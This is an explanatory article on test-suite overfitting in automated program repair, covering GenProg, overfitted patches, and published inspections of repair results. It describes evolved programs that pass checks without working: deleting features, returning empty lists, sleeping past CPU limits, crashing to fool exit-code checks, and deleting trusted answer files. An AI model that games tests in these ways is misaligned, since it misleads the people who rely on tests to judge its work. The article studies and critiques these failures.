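# Test-suite overfitting in genetic programming and automated program repair

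## How programs are found by running tests

Test-suite overfitting occurs when an automatically produced program passes every test used to select it but does the wrong thing on other inputs. It can arise whenever a computer writes or repairs code by producing many candidate programs, running each on a set of tests and keeping those that pass. Genetic programming has worked this way since the early 1990s, and automated program repair adopted the method in 2009. Language models now write much better candidates, but their patches still commonly count as fixes if they pass the tests.

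A test suite is a finite set of tests. *A Genetic Programming Approach to Automated Software Repair* (Forrest, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) defines a test as an input paired with an oracle, which takes the program's output and returns pass or fail. The oracle may be a stored answer, an assertion in the code, a trusted second program, or a person reading the result. It can also be wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), a framework for judging repair studies, points out that running more tests samples more of a program's behavior but does not verify the expected answers. The test harness consists of the scripts that run the tests and report the results to the search.

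In genetic programming, the tests are called fitness cases. The search starts with a population of programs, often random, and scores each by how many fitness cases it gets right. Programs with higher scores get more copies in the next generation. The search then mutates the copies by making small random changes, crosses them over by swapping parts between two programs, and repeats the cycle.

A standard exercise is the 11-multiplexer, a circuit with three address bits and eight data bits that should output the data bit selected by the address. It has 2,048 possible inputs. *Gene Expression Programming*, which introduced a variant of the method, drew a new sample of 160 each generation, 20 for each of the eight addresses. A program received one point per right answer and a bonus of 180 for every address on which it got all 20 right. A program that got all 20 right for one address and everything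 else wrong would score 200, while one that got 19 out of 20 right for every address would score 152. Selection uses only this score, and the designer chooses how to calculate it.

### GenProg, step by step

GenProg applied this machinery to existing C programs with a known bug. Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues (2009), in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming*, explain it on a toy version of Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor. In outline:

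```
gcd(a, b):
    if a = 0: print b
    while b ≠ 0:
        if a > b: a ← a − b
        otherwise: b ← b − a
    print a and exit
```

Given a = 0 and b = 55, the program correctly prints 55 but then subtracts 0 from 55 forever. The repair needs at least one test that shows the bug (a negative test) and some tests that the program already passes (positive tests). Here the negative test is gcd(0,55), which should print 55 and exit normally.

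If the negative test were the only test, a repair could pass it and still break the program. For example, replacing the whole body with two statements, print b and exit, makes gcd(0,55) pass, but gcd(1071,1029) then prints 1029 instead of 21. The positive tests are meant to rule out such variants, but whether they do depends on which tests someone wrote. Printing b is correct whenever b divides a, so a suite containing only gcd(0,55), gcd(12,4) and gcd(100,10) would accept the two-statement program.

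GenProg first looks for suspicious statements by recording which statements run during each test. A statement that runs only on the negative test gets weight 1.0, and one that runs on both kinds of test gets a small weight (0.01 in one setting, zero in another). GenProg never edits the rest. In the example, this singles out the line that prints b. Without the weighting from positive tests, the search on gcd failed every time.

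The 2009 system edited a program by deleting a statement, inserting a copy of another statement after it, or swapping two statements, each with equal probability. All inserted code came from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that a program missing a check in one place probably has it in another. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) dropped the swap, which had been up to ten times less successful than the other two edits, and added "replace" instead. It also stored each variant as a list of edits rather than a whole program, which let the system handle programs of millions of lines.

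Crossover mixes two program variants. In the early version of GenProg, the two programs exchanged everything after a random cut point along the suspicious path. With edit lists, GenProg joins the lists of two parents and drops each edit with probability one half. Forrest and her co-authors compared two kinds of crossover, found neither clearly better, and suggested that crossover might contribute too little for the choice to matter.

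Then GenProg compiles each variant, runs it on the tests and scores it:

fitness = 1 × (positive tests passed) + 10 × (negative tests passed)

A variant that does not compile scores zero. The weights 1 and 10 come from the 2009 experiments, which used 40 variants and at most ten generations per run. The gcd experiment had five positive tests and one negative test, so the unmodified program scores 5 and a perfect program scores 15. The program that prints b and exits scores at least 10. It is therefore more likely than the original to be used to produce new variants, even though it can no longer compute a greatest common divisor.

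Forrest and colleagues traced a similar case generation by generation, in a repair to a fragment of the code that froze Microsoft's Zune music players on December 31, 2008, by looping forever on the last day of a leap year. One variant gained two insertions in the first generation. It then passed one of the two negative tests and only one of the five positive ones. This earned it 11 points to the original's 5, even though it failed four tests that the original passed. It survived unchanged for four generations, mutated again in the sixth, and then passed all seven tests.

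GenProg stops at the first variant that passes every test and returns it. That variant usually contains unnecessary edits. In the gcd example, the search inserts the real fix, an exit after the line that prints b, but also a useless subtraction that never runs. GenProg then trims the patch by removing edits and rerunning the tests, until removing any single remaining edit would make a test fail. For gcd, only the exit statement remains, which is what a programmer would have written. Trimming uses the same tests as the search, so it makes a patch easier to read but doesn't check anything new.

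Running tests is also the slowest part of the search. On the Zune bug, a search with seven tests took 56 seconds on average and one with 24 tests took 641 seconds, with nearly the same success rate, so the researchers generally preferred a small number of tests. The later system reduced the time by scoring each variant on a random sample of the positive tests and running the full suite only on variants that passed the whole sample.

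*The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that relying on tests was controversial when GenProg was developed. But few real programs come with a formal specification, while many come with tests. According to the paper, tests are still the de facto standard for guiding and judging repair, including repair by machine learning.

### Plausible, correct and overfitted patches

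Researchers call this family of methods generate-and-validate repair. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, call a patch plausible if the patched program produces correct outputs for all inputs in the test suite. A correct patch removes the defect and keeps all intended behavior, tested or not. An overfitted patch is plausible but not correct.

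Plausibility is easy to check by rerunning the test suite. Correctness is harder to check because it depends on what somebody intended, and few people write all of that down. Many studies therefore use the developer patch, the fix made by the project's own programmers, as the reference. *ComPass* (2026), a tool for predicting correctness, defines a correct patch as a plausible one that is semantically equivalent to the developer's intended fix.

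A patch can be equivalent in meaning to the developer's version without having the same text. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that in one set of 177 patches judged correct, 45 differed in syntax from the developer's version and some changed a different part of the program. Even requiring equivalent meaning may be too strict. GenProg repaired a crash in OpenLDAP, a directory server, by deleting a faulty loop, which left the server unable to handle request tags numbered above 127. The developers' fix kept that ability. Le Goues and colleagues argue that the two patches behave identically in practice because the server's protocol defines only about 30 tags. A reader who thinks the server might one day need more tags could reasonably call the GenProg patch overfitted.

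### Why passing cannot settle correctness

Even if everyone agrees on what a program should do and every oracle is right, a program that passes the tests may still be wrong. In a small enough case, one can count how many different behaviors the tests allow.

Three inputs that are each 0 or 1 have 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A function assigns an output of 0 or 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible functions. In this example, the intended function is the majority function, which outputs 1 when at least two inputs are 1, and the test suite covers five of the eight combinations.

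| Inputs | In the suite? | Majority (intended) | All three are 1 | First is 1, and so is second or third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 111 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 011 | no | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 110 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each test fixes one output, which halves the number of candidates, so five tests cut 256 functions to eight. All eight pass the whole suite, but only one is the majority function. The other seven are wrong on at least one of the last three rows. They include the very simple function that outputs 1 only when all three inputs are 1.

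With n true-or-false inputs, 2 to the power (2ⁿ − k) functions pass any given set of k different tests. For the 11-multiplexer, 2¹⁸⁸⁸ functions pass the 160 fitness cases used in one generation. Drawing new cases every generation makes it harder for a program to survive by luck, but a program with a perfect score in one generation could still compute any of those functions.

A search picks programs, and many programs compute the same function, so the small example does not imply a one-in-eight chance of being right. *Phenotype Search Trajectory Networks for Linear Genetic Programming* (2022) studied programs of six instructions on three Boolean inputs and counted 6.4 × 10¹³ programs for 256 functions, an average of 250 billion per function. (That study scored programs on all eight input combinations, so a perfect score meant the function was right.) The passing function a search reaches first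 depends on how many programs compute each one and how close those programs are to the starting point.

A repair system starts from the buggy program, and deletion is one of its three possible edits, so a program with a feature missing is often one edit away. A correct fix may need several edits, or a statement that appears nowhere in the program. If it needs such a statement, GenProg cannot build it, and every patch that passes the tests is overfitted. The count proves that passing the tests does not guarantee a correct patch, but only experiments can measure how often passing patches are wrong.

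### The comparison with statistics

The word "overfitting" comes from statistics, where a model with enough freedom can closely match the data it was fitted to but predict new data badly. The usual precaution is to fit the model on one sample and evaluate it on another. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) applied this vocabulary to program repair, where the tests used to build a patch are training data and tests kept out of the search are held-out data. If researchers use the same tests to build and evaluate a patch, they cannot distinguish a correct patch from one that breaks behavior the tests don't cover.

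The more candidates a search tries, the more likely it is that a wrong program will pass the tests. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong program has a one in a thousand chance of passing a suite. If someone writes a single program without seeing the tests and it passes, that is decent evidence that it is correct. But a GenProg run scores about 400 variants. If all were wrong and independent, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰, or about 33%. Real variants descend from one another, and selection favors those that pass more tests, so the true figure could well be higher.

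The analogy with statistical overfitting is imperfect in two ways. Much statistical overfitting comes from noise in the data, whereas the expected answer in a test is usually exact and the errors occur in cases the tests don't cover. The second difference seems more serious. A fitted curve cannot alter its data points, but a candidate program runs on the machine that scores it, with whatever access that machine allows. In 2009, Weimer and colleagues advised running the tests in a sandbox, because a program that removes a temporary file might in theory evolve into one that deletes every file on the system. The same access can also change a score. Qi and colleagues found that in GenProg's later experiments on the language PHP, the patched interpreter also ran the script that reported whether the patch had passed.

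## First-hand reports of programs that passed without working

GenProg's developers encountered overfitted patches on the first programs they tried to repair. Westley Weimer, one of the developers, described a series of cases in a 2013 conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. He compared automated repair to a whiny child who is told to get into the bathtub and objects that nobody mentioned washing.

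His slides usually give both the test and the program that passed it, so readers can see how the program passed without working. They don't give the number of runs behind each case, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them.

In some of these cases the search broke a feature that no test covered. In others, a test ran the right code but accepted a wrong result, or the candidate program changed the files and processes that the test relied on. A fix for one kind of failure often doesn't prevent another.

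### A feature that no test used

The small web server nullhttpd, about 5,600 lines long, answers GET requests, which ask for a page, and POST requests, which send data such as the contents of a form. A bug in its POST code let an attacker exploit the server remotely. GenProg had a test for the bug and five tests of ordinary behavior, such as fetching the page index.html. GenProg's repair removed POST altogether, which stopped the attack and still passed all five ordinary tests.

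GenProg's weighting of statements made this outcome likely. No ordinary test sent a POST request, so all the POST-handling code got full weight, and deleting it was the quickest way to pass every test.

Weimer reports that adding a sixth test, which covered POST, produced a high-quality repair. GenProg replaced the faulty code with sound code from elsewhere in the program. Any variant without POST fails the new test. The POST statements that the test runs also lose most of their weight, so the search is less likely to change them.

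A repair that removes POST from a web server does no harm to a site that only serves fixed pages, but a site with a login form stops working. Le Goues and colleagues argue that deleting a feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no human operator is available. They cite an experiment in which GenProg fixed a vulnerability in PHP's text-replacement function but disabled replacements of single characters. When they replayed about 12,000 past requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

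But those requests came from one university department's reservation system, and another application might use single-character replacement on every page. An operator who knows this can decide whether to accept the loss. In the nullhttpd case, nobody made that decision because no test required POST to work.

### Checks that accepted too much

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked that the output was sorted. GenProg returned a program that always output an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order.

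These tests did run the sorting code, but they checked only that the output was in order, not that it contained the same items as the input. Weimer says that more tests gave a better repair. The new tests presumably checked something different, because a program that returns an empty list would pass the old check on any input.

Many variants never finish, so a repair system needs some way to stop them. One setup used a limit on processor time, which was a weak proxy for whether a program would finish. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, and because a sleeping program uses almost no processor time, they never reached the limit.

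*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, retells this case and cites Weimer's talk. Neither account gives the sleeping programs' test scores. The accounts are therefore good evidence of a way around the time limit, but it is unclear whether the programs were plausible patches.

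Weimer's slides name no cure for the sleeping programs. The obvious one is a limit on elapsed time. Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, applied GenProg's method to the low-level instructions that compilers produce, and they set an eight-second timeout on the build and on every test. A sleeping program would hit that limit just as a looping one would. (A mistake in reading exit codes, which made some crashes of PHP count as passes, needed a repair to the harness itself.)

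Some tests have the opposite fault and reject programs that work. In large open-source projects, Weimer found a test that passed only before December 31, 2012, and another that compared files' modification times with fixed values. A third generated a random ID starting with 999 but, because of a developer's typo, checked that it started with 9996. If the next character is a random digit, a correct program passes that test about one time in ten. A variant whose IDs always started with 9996 would pass every time, so a search that keeps whatever passes would be more likely to keep it than the correct program.

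GenProg's developers added a "sanity check" to catch such problems before the search begins. It verifies that the original program compiles, passes every test it should pass, and fails every test meant to show the bug. According to Weimer, the check exposed a large fraction of their early difficulties in reproducing bugs. It would detect an expired date, but it runs only the original program, so it could not have revealed that the sorting tests would accept an empty list.

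### Files and processes within the program's reach

When GenProg worked on assembly code and compiled programs, some tests compared the candidate's output file with a file of trusted output. Weimer describes a repair that deleted the trusted file and produced no output. This repair could pass only if the comparison treated a missing file as empty or counted an error as a match.

The trusted files, which store the expected answers, have to be kept where the candidate program cannot write, or the test harness has to restore them before each run. It would also help if the comparison failed any test whose trusted file is missing. Adding tests is the wrong fix here, because a program that can delete one trusted file can probably delete the next.

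Other variants disrupted the search without passing any tests. Some killed the command shell that had started them. Some kept requesting memory until it ran out and Linux killed GenProg itself. Others emailed the developers so often that Amazon's cloud service warned the researchers that they looked like spammers.

These behaviors can arise by accident. Since GenProg only reuses existing code, the instructions that deleted files or sent mail were probably in the original program, and an edit changed when they ran or what they acted on. Most such accidents lower a variant's score or stop the experiment, but one that removes the trusted answers can raise the score, and selection then favors that variant.

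### How well documented is the deleted file?

The story of the deleted file exists in more than one version. In Weimer's slides, a program deletes the trusted output and prints nothing. In a longer version by Lehman and colleagues, the fitness function rewarded programs for a small difference between their output and target output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs with perfect scores suddenly appeared, but when the researchers inspected them, they were clearly still broken. One program had deleted all the target files when it ran, and without them the test function gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.

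This failure is more serious than the one on the slide, where returning an empty list inflated only that program's own score. A program that deletes answers from a shared disk also changes the scores of programs that did nothing unusual. Once every program has a perfect score, selection can no longer favor the better ones.

Lehman and colleagues cite the 2010 paper by Schulte and colleagues for the story, but that paper does not contain it. Its experiments scored fitness by a weighted count of tests passed, not by difference from target output. The paper reports milder misbehavior: the compiler and assembler often stalled on mutated code, some variants ignored standard termination signals, and Linux's security measures routinely killed others. The researchers also left out two benchmark programs because the available test setups did not isolate runaway variants well enough.

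The researchers ran the tests inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shields the real one. This protects their own files, but a candidate program can still reach the trusted answers if those are in the virtual machine too.

The same group's later experiments on assembly code confirm the core of the story. Variants deleted key test files, and every subsequent variant then had perfect fitness until someone repaired the test framework. Only the 2018 account describes the fitness function based on differences and the sudden appearance of perfect programs after several generations.

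Schulte, Forrest and Weimer all co-wrote that account, so it may well be a first-hand memory with the wrong citation. It is unclear whether Weimer's slide describes the same event. The longer version describes a population full of perfect scores, which is a little odd because GenProg normally stops at the first variant that passes every test. This suggests that the setup scored whole generations at a time or kept running after a success.

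### Three questions for any test

Weimer proposed three questions for judging a test that a repair system will use:

- Can the empty program pass it?
- Can an infinite loop pass it?
- Can a program that always crashes pass it?

He gave two examples of checks to watch for. One passes any program that finishes within ten seconds, and the other passes any program whose output lacks a certain bad string. The table applies his questions to both checks, to the sorting test, and to a comparison with a non-empty stored answer. Its entries are for a harness that eventually stops an endless program, judges whatever the program printed, and ignores exit codes.

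| Check | Empty program | Infinite loop that prints nothing | Program that crashes at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishes within ten seconds | passes | fails | passes |
| Output lacks a bad string | passes | passes | passes |
| Output is in sorted order | passes | passes | passes |
| Output equals the stored answer | fails | fails | fails |

The questions take a minute to ask and would have exposed the sorting test, but they would have missed the other cases. The tests that fetched pages from nullhttpd would have rejected all three programs, since none of them can serve a web page, yet GenProg could still remove POST and pass. A comparison with a trusted file also rejects all three as long as the file exists. A busy infinite loop exceeds the limit on processor time, but a sleeping program does not.

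Mutation testing extends the same idea by making many small changes to a working program and checking that each changed version fails at least one test, apart from changes that don't affect its behavior. *Automated Program Repair*, a later lecture that repeats Weimer's cases, describes program repair as the dual of mutation testing, because a repair search looks for one changed version that passes every test.

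A repair search might therefore return any harmful change that survives mutation testing. In nullhttpd, for example, someone could have deleted the POST code by hand, rerun the five ordinary tests and seen them all pass.

Weimer also expressed the dependence on tests as a formula in which repair quality is the minimum of the technique's quality and the test suite's quality. Taken literally, this is too pessimistic, because a weak suite allows bad patches but does not force the search to find one. GenProg could have fixed the sorting program properly and passed the same tests. Still, the formula explains why he wanted the field to work on tests as well as search, since a more efficient search may just find the empty list sooner if the suite accepts it.

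He did not expect anyone to supply complete specifications. As an intermediate step, he suggested adding checks that capture part of what a program should do. Researchers could generate these checks by observing properties that hold whenever the program runs. For a sorting program, one such property is that the output has as many items as the input. That check alone would reject the empty list, without anyone writing out the expected answers.

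### The same failures in other evolved programs

Lehman and colleagues gathered their anecdotes by writing to mailing lists for researchers who run evolutionary search on computers. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, which they call a "greatest hits" collection. The collection cannot show how often evolved programs exploit their tests, because they asked for surprises rather than a record of every run. They think, from experience, that a gap between the intended goal and the measured one is likely the most common way that digital evolution surprises people, but this is a ranking of kinds of surprise, not an estimate of the share of runs that go wrong.

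The collection is more useful for showing that these failures also occur outside GenProg. In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software to control the brakes that stop aircraft as they land on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They created a force so large that its value overflowed in the simulator and sometimes became zero. The simulator then recorded no stress on the aircraft or the pilot and, like the sorting test, gave a useless result a perfect score.

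A case from a class at the University of Texas at Austin, also in 1997, resembles the GenProg variants that used up all the memory. Students entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry, an evolved neural network, won many games by immediately playing a move extremely far away. The opposing programs enlarged their stored boards to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and so forfeited the match.

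Charles Ofria's experiment is the closest to special-casing. He was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs. They passed the test and then copied quickly in the main experiment.

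Ofria first tried drawing the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones. This helped, but the programs then evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only part of the time. A program that performed such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and about half its descendants could go on to copy themselves faster. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent during the experiment itself and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

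## Manual inspection of published repairs

Weimer's cases show how a program can pass its tests without working, but not how often this happens. Estimating that requires checking every patch from an experiment. In 2015, Zichao Qi, Fan Long, Sara Achour and Martin Rinard at MIT did this for three repair systems with impressive published results and found that very few of the patches were correct.

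All three systems were run on defects from a benchmark of 105 that GenProg's developers collected from large C programs. GenProg's 2012 study reported fixes for 55 of them. RSRepair, which searches at random instead of by evolution, was reported to fix all 24 defects it was tried on, all of which GenProg had also reportedly fixed. AE, a successor to GenProg that tries to avoid testing equivalent patches twice, was reported to fix 54 of the 105.

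### Rerunning the tests and reading the patches

Qi and colleagues downloaded the patches and the tests, applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the inputs in the test suite and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Every patch should have passed, because a generate-and-validate system is supposed to return only patches that pass the suite. They then read each patch that passed, along with the surrounding code, to decide whether it removed the defect. For each plausible patch they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that exposes the fault. For RSRepair, they examined only the first five patches for each defect.

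| System | Patches examined | Plausible | Correct | Defects reported fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |

There are more GenProg patches than defects because the developers ran it several times on each defect with different random seeds. Of its five correct patches, three fix one defect in the Python interpreter and two fix one defect in PHP.

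Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 gave a wrong output on at least one input from the test suite that GenProg had used to accept them. The other 110 were plausible, meaning that they gave the right output on every input in the suite, but fewer than 5% of them were correct. Of the 55 defects that GenProg was reported to fix, 2 had a correct patch, 16 had only plausible but incorrect patches, and 37 had no plausible patch.

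Long and Rinard were building a competing repair system at the time, so they had some reason to want a low score. But for each plausible patch they called wrong, they published a test that anyone can run. Weimer also gave them feedback on a draft. The few "correct" labels have weaker support, because no test can prove a patch correct. If the count of correct patches is wrong, it could well be too high.

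### How wrong outputs counted as passes

Two faults in the testing setup account for all 304 of GenProg's implausible patches. One affected 137 patches to libtiff, a library and set of tools for TIFF images, and the other affected 167 patches to PHP.

The libtiff suite had 78 test scripts, and 73 of them checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, which by convention means success. Qi and colleagues call such a check a weak proxy because it is easier to pass than a check for correct output. A libtiff tool that writes a garbled image, or no image, can still exit with code 0. The researchers understood that libtiff's developers had written these scripts, and such tests may be good enough for programmers who are trying to write working code. But GenProg will keep any edit that avoids the error exit, and only 18 of its 155 libtiff patches were plausible.

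The PHP fault was in the test harness. PHP's developers wrote their test script in PHP, and GenProg's harness ran it on the newly patched interpreter. The harness checked only the eight bits of the result that hold the exit code and accepted the patch if they were zero. When a memory error kills a program, the operating system records the crash in a different eight bits and leaves the exit-code bits at zero, so the harness accepted patches that made the interpreter crash this way.

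A PHP patch could therefore be accepted by making the tests pass, by causing the test script to stop with code 0 despite a failed test, or by crashing the interpreter. In their conference slides, Qi and colleagues show an accepted patch that reduces PHP to a program that does nothing but exit with code 0. Of GenProg's 196 reported patches for 28 PHP defects, only 29, for five defects, were plausible.

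The other two systems, RSRepair and AE, had the same problem. RSRepair used GenProg's testing setup, and only 5 of its 75 libtiff patches were plausible. All of AE's 27 implausible patches were for libtiff or PHP.

Whether to call these patches overfitted depends on what counts as the test. They passed the scripts as written but failed on the suite's own inputs when their output was checked. Adding more inputs would not have helped while the scripts did not check the output. The researchers instead had to make the PHP harness run the test script properly and make the libtiff scripts compare images or their metadata with the correct results.

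### Patches that delete functionality

Many of the plausible patches looked complicated, but Qi and colleagues found that 104 of GenProg's 110 had the same effect as a single deletion. These patches either removed one statement or block, or inserted one return or exit that stopped later code from running. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. Some defects contributed many similar patches, but for 14 of the 18 defects where GenProg had a plausible patch, every such patch amounted to a deletion.

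One of these defects was in a libtiff check for integer overflow. Overflow occurs when a calculation, such as the size of an image in memory, gives a number too large for the computer to store. The stored number can then be far too small, so the program may reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. The check was supposed to catch this, but a coding mistake made it also reject input it should have accepted.

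The test suite included a case where the check fired by mistake but none where it needed to fire. The patches made the failing test pass by removing the check, which also brought back a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff. A remote attacker could use the hole to run code on the user's machine. As with the POST code in nullhttpd, the only test that exercised the feature was the one that exposed the bug.

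Other patches left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. Some removed the code that initializes a variable. The program then reads whatever is in memory, so the patch may pass on the test machine and fail on another.

Deleting code is sometimes the correct fix. All of GenProg's correct patches delete code, and the developers' own fix for the Python defect only deleted an if statement. But most of the developers' fixes changed or added logic. GenProg's creators had asked why their system found simple patches for bugs that people fixed with complex ones. Qi and colleagues answer that the simple patches didn't fix the defects, which needed the complex ones.

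The researchers also checked the patches for 11 defects from the two GenProg papers of 2009. Nine were wrong. The two correct ones were for example programs of fewer than 30 lines, a description that fits the gcd program and the Zune fragment.

### Kali, a system that can only delete

If most plausible patches amount to deletions, a system that does nothing else should find about as many. Qi and colleagues built one, called Kali, with three kinds of edit:

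- It replaces the condition of an if statement with "true" or "false", so that the same branch always runs.
- It inserts a return statement, so that the rest of the function never runs. If the function has to return a number, Kali tries both 0 and −1.
- It removes a statement, along with any statements inside it.

Kali ranks the program's statements by how likely they are to be related to the defect and keeps the top 500. It tries every change to a condition, then every inserted return, then every removal, each in ranked order. It accepts a patch that gives correct outputs on the whole test suite. Nothing in the search is random, and Kali never had more than 1,700 candidates for a defect, compared with what appear to be tens of thousands for the earlier systems. It usually found its patches in tens of minutes and never needed more than seven hours to try every candidate.

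It produced plausible patches for 27 of the 105 defects and correct patches for three. AE had produced the same numbers, while GenProg had produced plausible patches for 18 defects and correct patches for two.

The comparison with GenProg isn't quite fair. Kali ran with the corrected harness and scripts, while GenProg had used the faulty ones and stopped at the first patch that passed. With the corrected versions, some of GenProg's searches would have continued and might have found a plausible patch. On the other hand, GenProg needed a developer to name the source file to edit, while Kali searched the whole program.

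A difference of one correct patch is also too small to rank the systems. Kali's 27 plausible patches are better evidence that the tests were weak, because disabling some code was enough to pass the suite for about a quarter of the benchmark.

The researchers didn't recommend Kali for fixing bugs, but they thought its wrong patches could help a programmer find the fault. For 13 of the 24 defects where Kali had only a wrong patch, that patch changed a line the developers also changed.

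### Running GenProg again with better tests

When Weimer added a test of POST requests to nullhttpd's suite, GenProg found a good repair. Qi and colleagues also tried adding tests, this time on the benchmark. They corrected the harness and the scripts, added the tests that had exposed GenProg's wrong patches, and used the same random seeds to repeat every run that had produced a wrong patch.

These runs produced 13 new patches, for one defect in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. The researchers wrote two more tests to expose them and reran GenProg, which then produced no patches.

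One explanation they suggest is that GenProg may be unable to build a correct patch for these defects, because it can only delete code or reuse statements that are already in the program. Long and Rinard's own system, SPR, could build correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but GenProg could build only three of those patches.

The other possible explanation is that the search space contained correct patches but the search failed to find them. Most of the defects had just one failing test, so a variant could score higher than the original program only by passing that test, and the score didn't reflect partial progress toward a fix. Under these conditions, evolutionary search works little better than random search. RSRepair's developers reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg, although many of the patches they counted had passed only because of the faulty testing setup.

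The reruns cannot separate the two explanations, but the SPR comparison suggests that the limited edits mattered more. GenProg had found correct patches for two defects, so a better search would probably not have added many. Stronger tests cannot supply a correct patch that the system is unable to generate, but they can reject wrong ones, and having no patch is better than having one that reopens a security hole.

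### Inspections of Java repairs

The MIT researchers used a benchmark chosen by GenProg's developers, so they could not have picked defects that made GenProg look bad. Their results might still have been specific to old C programs with weak tests. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java*, Martinez, Xuan and colleagues (2017) tested three repair systems on 224 bugs from Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in open-source Java projects with modern test suites.

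Two of the systems, jGenProg and jKali, are Java versions of GenProg and Kali. The third, Nopol, repairs only conditions, either by changing the condition of an if statement or by adding a new condition in front of existing code. It records data while the tests run and uses a constraint solver to construct an expression that makes them pass.

The systems produced 84 plausible patches for 47 bugs, stopping at the first patch each time. One researcher compared each patch with the developers' fix and then discussed the verdict with a co-author in a live session. If they disagreed or had doubts, they labeled the patch "unknown".

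| System | Plausible patches | Correct | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jGenProg | 27 | 5 | 18 | 4 |
| jKali | 22 | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Nopol | 35 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| Total | 84 | 11 | 61 | 12 |

Only 13% of the patches were definitely correct, and counting every "unknown" patch as correct would raise the share to 27%. The researchers had built all three systems, so any bias would probably have increased the number of patches they labeled correct.

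One of the wrong patches closely resembles the sorting program that returned an empty list. A method in the Commons Math library should return an array of randomly drawn items, but it sometimes crashed when the items had different types. jKali deleted the line that puts items into the array, so the method returned an array of the right length with nothing in it. The patch passed because the test that had exposed the crash checked only that the array had length 1. jGenProg got the same result by replacing the line with one that had no effect.

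When the tests described the intended behavior well, the wrong patches tended to fit the particular test data. Martinez and colleagues give the example of a failing test that uses a 2×2 matrix, for which a patch may work only on matrices of that size. A deletion-only system like jKali would rarely produce this kind of special-casing.

Some repairs were good. In another Commons Math bug, a method call lacked an argument. jGenProg replaced the call with a complete one from elsewhere in the same class, which matched the developers' fix exactly. Neither of the other systems could repair that bug.

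Ye, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *A comprehensive study of automatic program repair on the QuixBugs benchmark*, found a lower share of wrong patches on much smaller programs. QuixBugs contains 40 classic algorithms, such as quicksort, each with a bug on a single line. Ten repair tools produced 338 plausible patches for 16 of the programs, and 53.3% of the patches were overfitted according to manual assessment. An earlier version of the study describes a strict rule, under which Ye and colleagues called a patch incorrect only if they could give a test on which its output differed from that of a correct reference program.

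The QuixBugs figure is not directly comparable with the Defects4J one. It measures the share of patches that are wrong, not the share of bugs for which a tool's first patch is wrong. QuixBugs had about 21 patches per repaired program, so a single program with many patches can change the percentage a lot. The QuixBugs programs are also short and implement well-known algorithms, which makes a correct repair easier to find and a wrong one easier to recognize.

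### How far human judges agree

Reading the 84 Java patches took more than ten full days, and the researchers rated 21 of them as hard to judge or beyond their expertise. The people who inspect patches have usually also built one of the tools being compared.

Le, Bao and colleagues (2019), in *On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment*, tested how reliable such labels are. They drew 189 patches at random from sets that three research groups had already labeled, and recruited 35 professional developers to judge them. Five developers judged each patch. They saw it beside the original developers' fix, with links to the source code and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the two were semantically equivalent.

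All five agreed on 118 of the 189 patches (62%), calling 95 of them wrong and 23 correct. A majority agreed on all but two of the 189. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.69 over pairs of developers. Le and colleagues consider this substantial and comparable to the agreement behind well-regarded datasets in other fields.

They also report that the research groups' own labels matched the majority for about 89% of the patches. The match rate differed greatly between the two main labels.

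| Research group's label | Patches | Majority said correct | Majority said wrong | No majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45 | 33 | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong | 135 | 2 | 133 | 0 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

When a group had called a patch wrong, the developers nearly always agreed. But they rejected 10 of the 45 patches that a group had called correct, and in six of those cases all five developers rejected the patch. If the developers were right, published counts of correct patches are more likely to be too high than too low.

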